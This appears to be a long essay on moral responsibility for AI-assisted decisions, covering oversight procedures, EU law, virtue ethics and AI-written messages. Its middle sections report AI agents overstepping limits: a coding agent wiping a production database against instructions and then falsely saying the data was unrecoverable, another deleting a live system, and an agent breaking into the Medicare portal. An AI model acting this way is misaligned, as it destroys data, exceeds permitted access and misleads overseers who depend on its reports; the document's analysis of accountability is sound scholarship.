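Jiang and Naumov give an example in which two factories each have 20 kg of a pollutant, and 15 kg is enough to kill the fish in a river. Factory A decides first, and B sees what A has done. If A dumps its pollutant, B can no longer save the fish. But A could not have guaranteed their safety either, because B might have dumped its own. So nobody is responsible for the dead fish. If A had held back, however, B could have saved the fish, and would have been responsible for their deaths if it had dumped its pollutant. Jiang and Naumov call A second-order responsible, because it is responsible for the fact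 that no one is responsible for the deaths.

They also give the example of a conference that assigns papers to reviewers. If a reviewer never reads an assigned paper, the reviewer is responsible. If nobody assigned the paper to a reviewer, the chair is responsible for that gap. If the chair falls ill and nobody has appointed a replacement, there is a gap at the second level too, and someone may be responsible at the third.

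Jiang and Naumov prove that this search always ends. If *n* people each act once, in a known order, someone is responsible at level *n* or below for any harm. They also show that checking whether a procedure leaves a gap at a given level falls into a harder class of computational problems as the level rises.

At the benefits office, nobody may have had the job of looking for bad rules, so nobody is responsible for missing the one about changed bank accounts. But the manager who could have given someone that job is responsible for not doing so. Her responsibility is easier to act on than shared responsibility because it involves one person and one omission.

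The proof applies only when people act in a fixed order and each acts once, which is not how real offices work. The definition also leaves out the epistemic condition, so it could pick out a manager who had no reason to think that anyone needed to look for bad rules. And it requires that people could have done otherwise, which Frankfurt's examples call into question. The definition is best used to find the first person to question about what she knew.

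### What procedure can supply

An office can settle much of this before anything goes wrong by deciding who does what and keeping evidence that they did it. Different procedures serve different senses of responsibility, and each can become a formality.

| Procedure | What it mainly serves | When it becomes box-ticking |
|---|---|---|
| A named person for each decision or system | Answerability, because the claimant knows whom to ask | The named person cannot find out the reasons |
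| Authority to stop the system | Accountability, because it is fair to blame someone for not stopping it only if they could | Anyone who used it would be in trouble for missing the quota |
| Logs | Answerability, and sometimes attributability, if they show that someone ignored a warning | They record the click but not what was on the screen |
| Appeal | Answerability, because someone has to respond to the claimant's reasons | The appeal goes back to the same model |
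| Audit | Accountability of managers, because it finds patterns that no single case shows | Nobody has to act on the findings |
| Redress | Accountability, because it makes amends | The office pays one claimant and leaves the earnings feed as it was |

None of these makes the caseworker a more conscientious person, though a log may help to show whether he was one.

In the opinion piece *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) argue that companies often use a required human review as a "liability shield". The review gives the company a legal defence and puts the reviewer in the moral crumple zone. Like other researchers, they want reviewers to have enough time and information, including information about whether anyone can undo the agent's action. They add that the power to refuse must be built into the system's architecture, because an agent can ignore a written policy.

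They illustrate the last point with a coding agent made by the company Replit. A user had told it not to touch production data during a freeze on changes, but it wiped a database with records of more than 1,200 executives. It then wrongly told him that he could not recover the data. The instruction did not stop the agent, but removing its permission to write to the database would have. Its false report is also a reason to log each action as it happens.

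According to Medsker and Virmani, in December 2025 Amazon required two people to approve certain changes, but had never extended this rule to AI agents. Its coding agent Kiro was supposed to fix a defect, but instead deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage. Amazon blamed "user error", because an engineer's permissions were too broad. That may well be true, but Jiang and Naumov would ask who was responsible for checking the permissions.

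An office can test whether its procedures have any effect by asking when someone last stopped the system, how many appeals succeeded and what changed after the last audit. If a system makes mistakes every week and nobody has ever stopped it, the authority to stop it is probably just a formality.

### Legal duties of oversight in the EU

European law already requires some of these procedures. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make them only if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them or if the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, state their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must include suitable safeguards.

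The *SCHUFA* ruling (C-634/21) shows how a many-hands problem can defeat such a right. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a lender a low score for a woman, and the lender refused her a loan. When she asked about the score, the agency gave only general information and said that its business partners made the decisions. The EU Court of Justice saw that this could leave her without protection, since the agency would deny having decided anything and the lender would not know how the score was calculated. It therefore treated the score itself as an automated decision when a lender relies heavily on it.

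The AI Act divides the duty of oversight between two organisations. Under Article 14, the provider of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes being able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the deployer, such as the benefits office, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, to monitor the system, to suspend its use if it presents a serious enough risk, and generally to keep its logs for at least six months.

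Article 14 requires providers to enable awareness of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argue that awareness is hard to enforce and may not reduce the bias. System design and conditions of use also cause the bias, and providers do not control those conditions. A warning on Daniel's screen would satisfy the wording of Article 14 but still leave him two minutes for each file. Laux and Ruschemeier propose technical standards that draw on research into how people work with AI and hold both providers and deployers accountable.

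In *Better together*, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) reach a similar conclusion about fairness. People expect human oversight to reduce bias, provide someone to hold to account, and bring empathy to decisions. The paper argues that the Act only partly supports these aims, because of how it splits duties between providers and deployers and because it lacks rules on oversight by the organisation as a whole. The Act also does not itself settle who must compensate the victim. The AI Liability Directive, which Buddeberg lists among the laws adopted in 2022, was only a proposal, and the European Commission has since withdrawn it.

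Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act will not apply to high-risk systems such as the benefits model until December 2027. Until then, a claimant in the EU has better legal grounds to contest an automated refusal under Article 22 of the GDPR, which already applies, than to complain that the office gave its reviewer no time.

### An agent in the Medicare portal

In June 2026 one of OpenAI's AI agents broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from documents the government later released to parliament. Someone had asked the agent, which was internal and lacked the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency. It then found a way into the Medicare portal and retrieved public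 and non-public data. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patients' records or personal information.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the United States) | The agent breaches the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach after reviewing past runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public |
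| 11 September | Services Australia's staff notice the email |
| 15 September | They confirm that the vulnerability exists |
| 6 October | OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appears before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney |

Quite possibly, nobody at OpenAI intended or foresaw this break-in. But the company chose to run an agent with weaker safeguards and internet access, and it could have learned of the breach sooner from the records it had. On List's account, it was well placed to judge what it was doing. The breach may not express anything the company stood for, but the delay of at least 29 days before it told anyone in Australia is different, because people at OpenAI knew about the breach and decided to wait.

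Kwon gave the inquiry two reasons for how OpenAI handled the incident. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the company wanted to understand more of the facts first. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that staff thought of it as a technical matter for their technical counterparts, which explains why ministers did not hear from them. These are real reasons, but Kwon accepted that they were not good enough. Waiting left a government website open to anyone else who found the same weakness, although waiting for certainty can be responsible when a mistaken warning would do harm.

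Usually the injured party demands an answer and the responsible party gives one. Services Australia could not demand one because it did not know about the breach, and Kwon agreed that it might never have found out without OpenAI's email. When only one party has the logs, being answerable has to include telling the other party that something happened. An email to a public inbox barely does this. Staff at Services Australia took almost 36 hours to notice the email, and the prime minister's office did not hear of the breach until nine days after OpenAI sent it. Australia caused some of that delay, but OpenAI contributed to it by choosing that inbox.

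The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* notes that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, declined to appear. His presence would have attracted more attention, but the inquiry only needed someone who knew the reasons and could commit the company to changes. Kwon apologised, and said OpenAI would now notify affected parties at once, even with partial information, and was checking its agents' tests back to November 2025. He also said the company monitored models in training in real time, which had let it alert the state of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. That alert is better evidence than the apology, because it shows the new procedure worked at least once.

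Kwon spoke for the company as "we", and the published accounts of his evidence do not name anyone whose job was to tell Australia. If nobody had that job in August, then whoever could have assigned it was responsible for leaving it unassigned. An apology from the whole company does not identify that person, and the inquiry could reasonably have asked who it was.

Accountability also includes the possibility of a sanction, which a company cannot impose on itself. At the time of the hearing, the Australian government was still considering whether the breach had broken the law and whether to make reporting such incidents compulsory. OpenAI said it would welcome a reporting rule. Such a rule would give companies less discretion over how long to wait before reporting an incident.

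## Can two identical decisions differ morally because of how they were made?

Even if a benefits office keeps logs, hears appeals and names someone accountable for every refusal, its caseworkers may not care whether the refusals are right. It is not obvious that their indifference matters morally when a refusal is correct.

Suppose two people claim a benefit, and both earn more than the limit. Ruth reads the first file because she thinks the claimant is owed a correct decision. She checks the payslips, considers whether any exemption applies, and approves the refusal. Colin has just as much time for the second file, but he sees a low score and clicks "approve" without opening it. Both refusals are correct, and the letters are worded identically. Neither claimant appeals or finds out what the caseworker did.

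Colin was lucky. If the second claimant had lost her job in March, he would still have approved the refusal, while Ruth would have noticed. Philosophers disagree about whether this makes his refusal morally worse or only shows something about him or his office.

### Act, agent and policy

Consequentialists judge actions by their results. In *Utilitarianism*, John Stuart Mill wrote that someone who saves a person from drowning does the right thing, whether from duty or in the hope of a reward. He added that the motive affects only what we should think of the rescuer. On this view, Colin's refusal was as good as Ruth's. Consequentialists who judge by expected results would say he chose worse, because he risked a claimant's income to save himself a few minutes.

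They would also ask what happens if caseworkers regularly approve refusals unread, and the answer depends on how many errors result. In the earlier example, where review left 54 errors and the system alone would have left 50, a consequentialist who counted all errors equally would tell the caseworker to stop reviewing. Keles (2025), in *Distributed Virtue and the Phantom Agent*, says that utilitarian reasoning is useful for making such rules but hard to use for assigning responsibility for a particular harm.

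Immanuel Kant described a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same fair price because cheating would be bad for business. The shopkeeper does what duty requires, but out of self-interest, so Kant thought his action had no moral worth. Colin also did what the law required, but he did it to avoid work. A Kantian could criticise the principle he acted on as well as his motive, since he was prepared to refuse people without checking whether they were entitled to the money. Keles adds that, from a Kantian perspective, a judge who uncritically adopts an algorithm's sentence gives up her own moral judgement and risks becoming an instrument.

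Virtue ethicists start with character. *Virtuous Organizations in the Age of AI* (Giarmoleo, Pablo and colleagues, 2026) describes virtue ethics as "first-person ethics" because it evaluates an action from the point of view of the person doing it. A virtue ethicist would ask whether a just and attentive person would decide claims as Colin does.

| | The two refusals | The two caseworkers | A policy of approving unread |
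|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist | Equally good, unless expected results count | Ruth is preferable if her habits lead to better results | Wrong only if another policy would have better results |
| Kantian | Both conform to duty | Only Ruth acted from duty | Wrong if it ignores what each claimant is owed |
| Virtue ethicist | Both are what a just person would have decided | Only Ruth decided as a just person would | Bad if it makes caseworkers careless, even when results are good |

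The three therefore disagree less about the refusals themselves than about how much the other two columns matter.

### Acting from virtue

In Book II, chapter 4 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle considers an objection to his view that people become just by doing just things, which is that anyone who does just things seems to be just already. He replies that a person can write something grammatical by chance or because someone else told them what to write, while a grammarian writes it from their own knowledge of grammar. Colin is like the person who was told what to write.

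Aristotle then contrasts virtue with crafts. A well-made table is good whatever the carpenter was thinking. But people act justly only if they know what they are doing, choose the act for its own sake, and act from a firm and settled character. Colin does not know that he is refusing someone who is over the limit, and he chooses to click only because it is easy. Ruth meets the first two conditions, though we cannot tell from one careful afternoon whether her character is settled.

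In philosophers' terms, Colin acted in accordance with virtue, and Ruth, if she is reliably like this, acted from virtue. A virtue ethicist can therefore say that both refusals were just but only Ruth acted justly. A sceptic could reply, against Aristotle, that a refusal letter can be judged as a table is, by its own qualities rather than its maker's character. The claimant has to live with the result, and Colin's letter serves her exactly as well as Ruth's would have.

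Ruth also needs practical wisdom, which Aristotle describes in Book VI as the trained ability to see what matters in a particular case and act on it. He says young people can be excellent mathematicians but are not practically wise, because knowledge of particular cases takes years of experience. He distinguishes practical wisdom from cleverness, which is skill at achieving any goal, good or bad. A manager who found the most efficient way to cut payments to people entitled to them would be clever in this sense.

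Aristotle also says that reaching the right conclusion by a false step is not good deliberation. Suppose the model flags a man because he changed banks, and he turns out to have undeclared earnings. The refusal would be correct, but a caseworker who accepted the change of bank as evidence would have reasoned badly.

In Book VI, Aristotle also describes understanding, which people use to judge what someone else proposes, whereas they use practical wisdom to determine what to do. Understanding fits the reviewer's job quite well. Ruth needs it to assess a draft refusal, and it seems to require some idea of what she would have decided herself.

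### Judging a system nobody can see into

Ruth could weigh the first claim because everything relevant was in the file. She could not do this for the claimant who changed banks, because her screen showed only a score. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) argue that people with good character and well-trained judgement can still use opaque systems responsibly. Their argument is philosophical, and they report no experiment. Most of their examples are military, but they think the argument applies wherever people use these systems.

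Wood and Rebera distinguish two kinds of opacity. A system is opaque in practice if people could understand it, but it has too many parts to check or its developers retrain it before anyone finishes checking. It is opaque in principle if nobody could understand it, for instance because its internal layers have no meaning that people can identify. They think almost all systems trained on large datasets are opaque in both ways.

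They believe that people can notice what matters in a situation without following a rule. A targeting system may correctly identify an enemy soldier whom the law allows an army to kill. A person may see that the soldier is bathing or enjoying the sunshine, and hesitate. Philosophers disagree about whether it is wrong to kill such a "naked soldier", but the person noticed something that could matter even though nobody told them to look for it.

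People can use the same sensitivity to judge the AI system. An experienced animal handler learns to recognise small signs of what an animal is about to do, without seeing what it is thinking. Wood and Rebera think an operator can similarly learn when an AI system is reliable and when it is close to its limits. Explanations can help, but they are only part of how the operator learns this.

The most important decision is whether to use an opaque system at all. Wood and Rebera say that by default people should use a predictable system or do the work themselves. They treat judgement as a limited resource, which fatigue, stress and overload can exhaust. Experienced people use less of it on each decision. Someone should consider an opaque system when doing without it would leave them with too little judgement for later decisions.

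In Wood and Rebera's main example, a military commander is watching an enemy mobilise. She can manage for now, but not if the enemy opens another front or begins sabotage behind her lines. Her colleagues are equally busy, and simpler systems would not save her enough effort. She could have an opaque system analyse some of the intelligence, or launch interceptors when certain triggers are met. She could also let it choose and attack targets by itself, but only incoming missiles and drones. She has to judge how much she can still handle, which Wood and Rebera argue takes honesty and the courage to admit her limits.

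In one thought experiment, a meter shows how much judgement a person has left, from 100 down to 0. Anyone who has handed decisions to an opaque system should finish the day close to 0. If they have plenty left, they delegated too much or too early.

This would be a strange rule for Ruth, because the last claimants of the day would get the worst of her attention and she would have nothing left for an emergency. Tired people are also bad at judging how tired they are. Wood and Rebera accept that some people lack the self-knowledge to make these decisions and say that a superior should then decide for them, but at the benefits office that superior is the manager who set the quota.

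The comparison with animals has a different weakness. A handler who misreads a dog usually finds out quickly, but Ruth seldom learns which of her refusals were wrong, so she could feel that she knows the system when she doesn't. The office could tell her how appeals were decided and whether she caught any errors it had planted.

Wood and Rebera also argue that if people's sensitivity to situations could be written down as rules, developers would probably have built it into their systems already. But the systems that worry them learn from examples, as people partly do, rather than following rules that somebody wrote. Even though nobody can write practical wisdom down, a machine might still learn to reach the same verdicts. People still have reason to be cautious, because they have no list of rules against which to check what the machine has learned.

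### What happens to people who stop deciding

Aristotle says that people become just by acting justly, as they become builders by building. If he is right, the habit of approving files unread does harm that can't be seen in any single refusal. Colin gets used to not looking, and may lose the ability to notice what matters in a claim.

Shannon Vallor calls this loss moral deskilling. She compares it to how automation devalued the skills of machinists and artisans, and suggests that people need practice in moral skills to develop practical wisdom. She also thinks technology could improve these skills. Giarmoleo and colleagues apply her worry to hospitals and care homes, where staff who rely on robots may become worse at reassuring patients or helping them manage pain. A nurse may also pay attention to the robot instead of the patient.

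Giarmoleo and colleagues borrow a distinction from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre. A practice such as nursing has internal goods, including the skill and compassion that nurses develop by doing it well. The institution around it also needs external goods such as money, and pursuing them can damage the practice. The quota at the benefits office damages the work of deciding claims in this way. Because the quota measures files cleared, a caseworker gains nothing under it by getting better at understanding people's circumstances.

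In *The perfect technological storm*, Kaas (2024) describes a related danger called moral complacency, in which people give up responsibility for decisions they make with AI. He thinks three problems combine to cause it: people cannot see how the system works, they trust it too much, and it is unclear who is responsible for the result. Unlike a deskilled caseworker, a complacent one may still be able to judge a claim well, but he has stopped thinking of it as his job. Colin seems complacent, so clearly understanding that he is responsible for the refusal would probably help him more than extra practice.

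Wood and Rebera answer the worry about deskilling by arguing that people who use opaque systems only as a last resort will keep their skills. They concede that people will always turn first to a system that saves a great deal of effort, and that the skill it replaces could waste away. They know of no sure remedy.

Yang (2026) is more optimistic in *Against Moral Deference*, an article in an undergraduate philosophy journal. Yang is responding to Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman, who argue that exercising practical wisdom is part of living well, so people lose something by handing their decisions to AI, even if it decides more fairly. Yang argues that AI systems cannot bear responsibility, even if they become far more autonomous. People therefore cannot pass their moral judgement on to them, and have a reason to stay involved. They do have this reason, but they may not act on it. Colin is answerable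 for every click and still doesn't read the files, and the experiments on automation bias suggest that he is not unusual.

There is very little direct evidence that using AI weakens people's moral judgement over time. Vallor presents the idea as a hypothesis. Giarmoleo and colleagues offer a theory of how organisations should use AI, but do not measure nurses' skills. IEAI's *Research brief on responsible design of intelligent decision support systems* says only that relying on such systems "could" harm people's ability to reflect on ethical questions for themselves. In the die-roll experiments, people cheated more when a machine reported for them, but this difference between ways of reporting was not a change in anyone's character.

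A good test of moral deskilling would follow new caseworkers for several years, with some deciding a share of their claims unaided. Researchers could then give everyone the same difficult files, without scores or drafts, and see what they noticed. Until someone does this, moral deskilling is a plausible prediction based on how other skills fade without practice.

### Someone to bear the weight

The case against Colin has so far concerned only Colin himself. Susienka (2026) argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* that a grave decision, even a correct one, can also wrong the person it affects if nobody has really made it. She focuses mainly on decisions by people who already have duties to the person concerned, such as a judge sentencing a defendant or a doctor treating a patient.

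Susienka's argument depends on Stephen Darwall's idea of recognition respect, which people are owed simply because they are human moral agents. She thinks that when a decision will change someone's life, respecting them in this way requires a person to bear the decision's moral weight. The decision-maker has to endorse the decision as their own, knowing what it will mean for this particular human being. A judge who only reports an AI system's sentence has not done this. The system cannot do it either, because it has no self-awareness and does not share the vulnerability that lets people feel compassion for one another.

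Susienka also objects to judging people by statistics about others who resemble them. She says she deserves a judgement about her own case, not a prediction that might rest on her zip code or what her parents did. This is a good objection to the model that counted a change of bank against a woman who had left her husband. But she goes too far when she says probability tells us nothing about an individual case. Ruth relies on probability when she accepts a payslip as genuine, since most payslips are.

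Susienka thinks people who hand over grave decisions damage their own dignity too. Applying a law to someone makes a judge consider whether the law is good. If Ruth keeps having to refuse people who are £2 over the limit, she may come to think the limit is unfair and say so. Nobody at the office is likely to question the limit if no one looks at these cases.

Adding a person to approve the system's output may not be enough, because that person is under pressure to agree with it. Susienka therefore proposes a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, which the public should choose by discussing what it wants to protect. She suggests these cases will probably concern liberty, health and relationships. Losing a benefit that pays the rent might well qualify, though probably not a small discount on a bus pass.

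Susienka's view resembles the argument that decision-makers owe people due consideration, but it asks for more than sound reasoning. Ruth could reason perfectly about a refusal and feel nothing, whereas Susienka says that a life-changing decision about another person "ought not leave us cold". This is convincing for a judge who sentences someone to life in prison, but it is a lot to ask of a caseworker who refuses 30 people a day. A caseworker who felt every refusal that deeply might not last a year in the job. It is more realistic to ask her to remember that each file concerns a person, and to stop when something in it ought to trouble her.

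### Can a team of people and machines have a virtue?

Keles calls an AI system a "phantom agent" because it pursues goals and affects what happens, but has no inner life and cannot answer for anything. She suggests that virtues and vices can still be "distributed" across the system and the people who design and use it.

Keles's main example is an airliner's cockpit. A safe flight depends on attentive pilots, a predictable autopilot and how well they work together. She thinks that in the 2009 Air France crash, the pilots and the machine together lacked the practical wisdom to cope, which doesn't mean that the pilots were unwise or the autopilot badly designed. Similarly, a trading algorithm and its supervisors could be greedy as a team if the firm rewards profit and ignores the harm it does to others.

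One objection is that virtue requires intentions and feelings, which AI systems lack. Keles replies that people already call software "trustworthy" and procedures "fair", and that these descriptions can refer to how the parts of a system work together to achieve something morally valuable. She accepts that a medical AI system that puts patients before costs has no virtue of its own, and that people have built their priorities into it.

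This reply makes distributed virtue sound more like good design than virtue in Aristotle's sense, since a cockpit does not choose safety for its own sake. The idea is still useful because it directs attention to how the parts fit together. An office could employ conscientious caseworkers and buy an accurate model, and still treat claimants carelessly because its screen shows the score before the file. Keles does not want the idea to excuse anyone and insists that somebody behind the phantom agent must answer for it, so the office would still need to ask who chose the screen.

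### Is character stable enough to matter?

In 1973 the psychologists John Darley and Daniel Batson sent 40 theology students one at a time to another building to give a short talk. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway. Among students told they had time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 10% of those told they were late. Whether their talk was about the Good Samaritan made no significant difference.

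Situationist philosophers, including Gilbert Harman and John Doris, use results like this to argue that small features of a situation often explain behaviour better than character does. If they are right, virtue ethicists are wrong to explain Ruth's care by her settled character. She might approve files unread if, like Daniel, she had only two minutes for each.

Defenders of virtue ethics reply that Aristotle never thought full virtue was common, so they are not surprised that most students in a hurry walked past. A practically wise person would also know that haste makes people careless, and would try to avoid deciding in a hurry. The experiment was also small, with each student observed only once.

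This defends virtue as an ideal, but an office has to employ ordinary people. If the manager wants careful decisions, she should give Daniel more time before she sends him on an ethics course. Colin is harder to excuse because he had a quiet afternoon.

### Who benefits from Ruth's care?

Critics also complain that virtue ethics focuses too much on the person deciding. The claimant needs the right amount of money, and it may seem self-indulgent for Ruth to worry whether she is refusing the claim virtuously.

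But a just person thinks about the case in front of her, not about her own justice. Ruth is thinking about payslips and exemptions, and she reads the file for the claimant's sake. Her attention made no difference to this case, but it also protects people whose cases are less straightforward. The critics are right that her attention would be a poor substitute for the money, since a claimant would rather be paid without much thought than wrongly refused after careful thought.

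The objection is more serious when the machine decides more fairly. Suppose a model wrongly refuses 10 of every 1,000 claimants, while caseworkers who read every file wrongly refuse 40 and are harsher on people with foreign names. If the office insists on caseworkers, 30 more people in every 1,000 lose money they are owed, and having somebody weigh their claims does not justify that harm. Susienka allows that a person who has faced biased treatment might prefer an AI judge, and does not think anyone should prevent this. She also accepts that AI may sometimes be the best option overall, though she would still count the missing human decision as a loss.

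A virtue ethicist can agree, because practical wisdom includes knowing when someone or something else judges better. Ruth might compare her own record with the model's, decide to let it handle ordinary income cases, and spend the time she saves on claims it handles badly. She would then approve some refusals unread, as Colin does, but she would have good evidence for relying on the model and would stop if that evidence changed. The office should not tell claimants whose refusals she approved unread that a caseworker has considered their files.

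### From bad character to blame

The virtue ethicist Rosalind Hursthouse defines a right action as what a virtuous person would characteristically do in the circumstances. A virtuous caseworker would have refused both claimants, so on a simple reading of the definition Colin acted rightly. If his action is described as "approving a refusal without reading the file", he acted wrongly. The definition does not settle which description to use, or what anyone may do to him if he acted badly.

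The unread approval is attributable to Colin because it expresses his carelessness. Whether anyone may hold him accountable for it depends on what he owed to others. His job required him to read the file, and he had the time, so his manager can fairly reprimand him. The claimant did not lose any money she was entitled to, so he owes her no compensation.

She could still object that he gambled with her income. A driver who reads his phone at the wheel and gets home safely injures nobody, but the people he passed could reasonably resent the risk he took with their lives. How much we should blame Colin depends on how large the risk was and how much he knew about it. If he knew that the earnings records were often out of date, he took a serious risk with her rent. If he had good evidence that the model was almost never wrong in cases like hers, he did little wrong by relying on it, though he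 should have told his manager that he had stopped reading the files.

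## Who answers for a message written or sent by AI?

The letter that Colin approved unread closed a claim and included a statement that the claimant's income was over the limit. She would naturally take this as the office's word. Messages carry commitments that scores and rankings do not. Asserting something commits a person to its truth, promising commits them to doing something, and apologising means accepting that they did wrong. When software has chosen the words, it is not obvious who has made the commitment, or whether anyone has.

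### How much the sender contributes

*AI-Mediated Communication* (Hancock, Naaman and Levy, 2020) defines the term as communication between people in which a computational agent modifies, augments or generates messages on someone's behalf. The definition leaves out assistants such as Siri, which represent nobody, and algorithms that only rank or filter what people see.

Two of the scales they propose help order the common forms. Magnitude is how much the AI changes a message, and autonomy is how far it can act without the sender's supervision.

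| Form | Magnitude | Autonomy | What the sender contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | Low | Low | The content and nearly all the words |
| Suggested reply | High, but for a short message | Low | A choice between a few replies |
| Full draft | High | Low, if the sender reads it | A request, and approval of the result |
| Message sent unread | High | High | Instructions given in advance |

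The length of an AI-written message is a poor guide to how much control the sender has over it. Someone who checks every line of a ten-page report drafted by AI has more control than someone whose phone automatically replies "Sounds great!" to a friend's request for help moving house. Suggested replies can also influence what the sender chooses to say. Hancock and colleagues mention a study of a messaging app whose suggestions were too positive. A sender who sees three cheerful acceptances has to make an effort to refuse.

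### Whose words are they?

The philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished the content of an utterance from its force, which is what the speaker does with it. A statement, a question and a threat can all have the same content, for example that the prince is wearing a wig. In *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, Nickel (2013) argues that content and force can have different sources. Navigation software can compose driving directions from Amsterdam to Irkutsk that perhaps no human has considered, so it makes sense to call the software an author of their content. But Nickel thinks it would be absurd to hold a computer accountable for a promise or an assertion. If anyone is responsible for the force of the words, it is the person or company that put the software to use.

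Nickel calls this proxy speech. In his example, Bart sends his eight-year-old daughter Lisa to the shop for whole wheat flour. Lisa chooses the brand and does the talking, but anyone who wants to know why Bart bought the flour has to ask Bart. Nickel also warns that companies might exploit any doubt about the arrangement. He imagines a company whose automated system sells plane tickets without accounting for a recent price rise. The company then claims that the agreements are not binding because they did not reflect its intentions.

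Later philosophers have asked whether the machine itself can assert anything. In *AI Assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue that it can only if its outputs have the function of describing things and the people it deals with can sanction it. They think some fine-tuned language models may meet the first requirement, but doubt that the chatbots they considered meet the second, because a system with no interests loses nothing when people stop believing it. *Chatting with Bots* (2024), by Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne, treats chatbots as "proto-assertors", which do something close to asserting. Neither view identifies anyone the recipient of a false message can complain to, so the idea of proxy speech is still needed to explain who answers for it.

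Löhr argues in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* that proxy speech cannot always explain who answers for what a chatbot says. Someone who tells a friend that the bank is open on Sundays is answerable to that friend in particular for whether this is true. Löhr imagines a home assistant, Alexa 2.0, that keeps learning after it is sold. It agrees to turn on the oven at 6 pm, but the owner comes home to cold food. Amazon's technicians find no defect and explain that the assistant still has to learn. Löhr thinks that the owner cannot then reasonably hold Amazon to what the assistant said, and that there is nobody else to answer for it. On this view, we must either extend the idea of responsibility to some chatbots, which Löhr prefers, or accept that they do not really speak.

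This is a real difficulty for a companion that talks to its owner all day on nobody's behalf, but much less of one for a message in somebody's name. A student who gets an email from her supervisor has no relationship with the software and may not know that it exists. She takes the email as her supervisor's word because the supervisor has set it up that way. Löhr accepts proxy speech in similar cases. If a customer orders chocolate from Amazon through the assistant and receives socks, Amazon owes the apology.

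### A notice, a promise and an apology

Suppose the agent that handles the research leader's correspondence sends three messages in her name, and she reads none of them.

The first is a notice that reads "Thursday's seminar starts at three." The seminar starts at two, but the agent used last term's timetable. The research leader has asserted the wrong time by proxy, because she gave the agent the job of sending notices and her students had no reason to doubt this one. She didn't lie, and she knew the right time herself, but she owes a correction to anyone who arrived late. If the time had been right, hardly anyone would mind that she never read the notice, because students want to know when the seminar starts and don't need evidence of her attention.

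The second message, "I'll send you comments on your chapter by Friday," is a promise. A promise normally expresses a decision, and the research leader has decided nothing. She still seems bound by it, rather than answerable only for a misleading email, because she let the agent make arrangements for her, commenting on chapters is part of her job, and the student has put off submitting the chapter to wait for her. If she discovers the promise before Friday, she should write the comments or ask the student to release her. If she discovers it after the deadline, her fault is having let an agent make a promise for her without telling her, which is less serious than knowingly breaking one.

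A proxy's authority has limits. Bart trusted Lisa to choose the flour, but not to sell the house. If the agent promised the student a permanent job, the student ought to check with the research leader that she meant it, and she could reasonably refuse to honour the promise. She would still owe the student an explanation, and perhaps more if the student had turned down another job.

The third message is an apology: "I'm so sorry I missed our meeting. I know how hard you worked to prepare." *Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) discusses chatbots that apologise for their own errors, but its account is useful here too. It contrasts rote apologies, such as a bank's recorded message about a delay, with what the philosopher Nick Smith calls categorical apologies, which have twelve features, including accepting responsibility, feeling regret and undertaking to reform. It argues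 that chatbots lack the moral agency to apologise, and that pretending otherwise is little use. People can learn something about the world by treating a chatbot's statement as a make-believe assertion, but if they pretend that it is sorry, they learn only something imaginary about the chatbot.

Unlike a chatbot, the research leader is in a position to apologise, because she is the one who missed the meeting. But she doesn't know she missed it, so she cannot regret it or resolve to do better. She can delegate writing and sending an apology, but nobody can be sorry on her behalf. The student has arguably received something worse than the bank's recording, which at least contains no claim to know how hard anyone worked. To put this right, the research leader would have to find out what happened and apologise herself.

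### Is reading the draft enough?

If the research leader reads and understands each message before sending it, she has made the assertion and the promise herself. A lease binds the person who signs it, even if a lawyer drafted it. The apology can also become hers if she recognises what she did and regrets it. Some messages may also owe part of their value to the effort of writing them. Hancock and colleagues ask whether automated birthday wishes will lose their value for this reason, but they do not test it.

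But readers also infer from a message what its writer is like, and a sender can approve every sentence without noticing the impression they create together. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*. In their main study, 1,501 British adults rated their agreement with three political propositions from 0 to 100, and for each one listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. One of three AI models then wrote a paragraph based on the rating, the list or the person's own paragraph, and the person edited it until they felt it reflected their opinion. Another 10,017 people, who did not know that AI was involved, rated the paragraphs and their writers.

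Writers edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, and most of their edits were minor. They preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases, and in about half of those they said it reflected their opinion better. But readers formed a different impression of the same people.

| What readers rated, from 0 to 100 | Average change with AI |
|---|---|
| How informative the paragraph was | +23.4 |
| How optimistic the writer seemed | +9.6 |
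| How clear the paragraph was | +9.5 |
| How confident the writer seemed | +7.8 |
| How extreme the writer's opinion seemed | more than +4 |
| How angry the writer seemed | −3.7 |

Readers also thought the writers were better educated and richer. The changes were about half as large when the AI model rewrote the person's own paragraph as when it worked only from a rating.

Most writers said they would not want AI to make their political views seem more extreme. But when Röttger and colleagues warned a new group of writers about such effects, this did not reliably change how often they edited the AI paragraph or preferred it. In another study, the researchers used software to select the draft that best preserved each writer's position. This cut the exaggeration by 55%, but writers then preferred the AI version in 49% of cases, down from 59%. Writers had liked seeming clear and confident, and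 the selected drafts made them seem less so.

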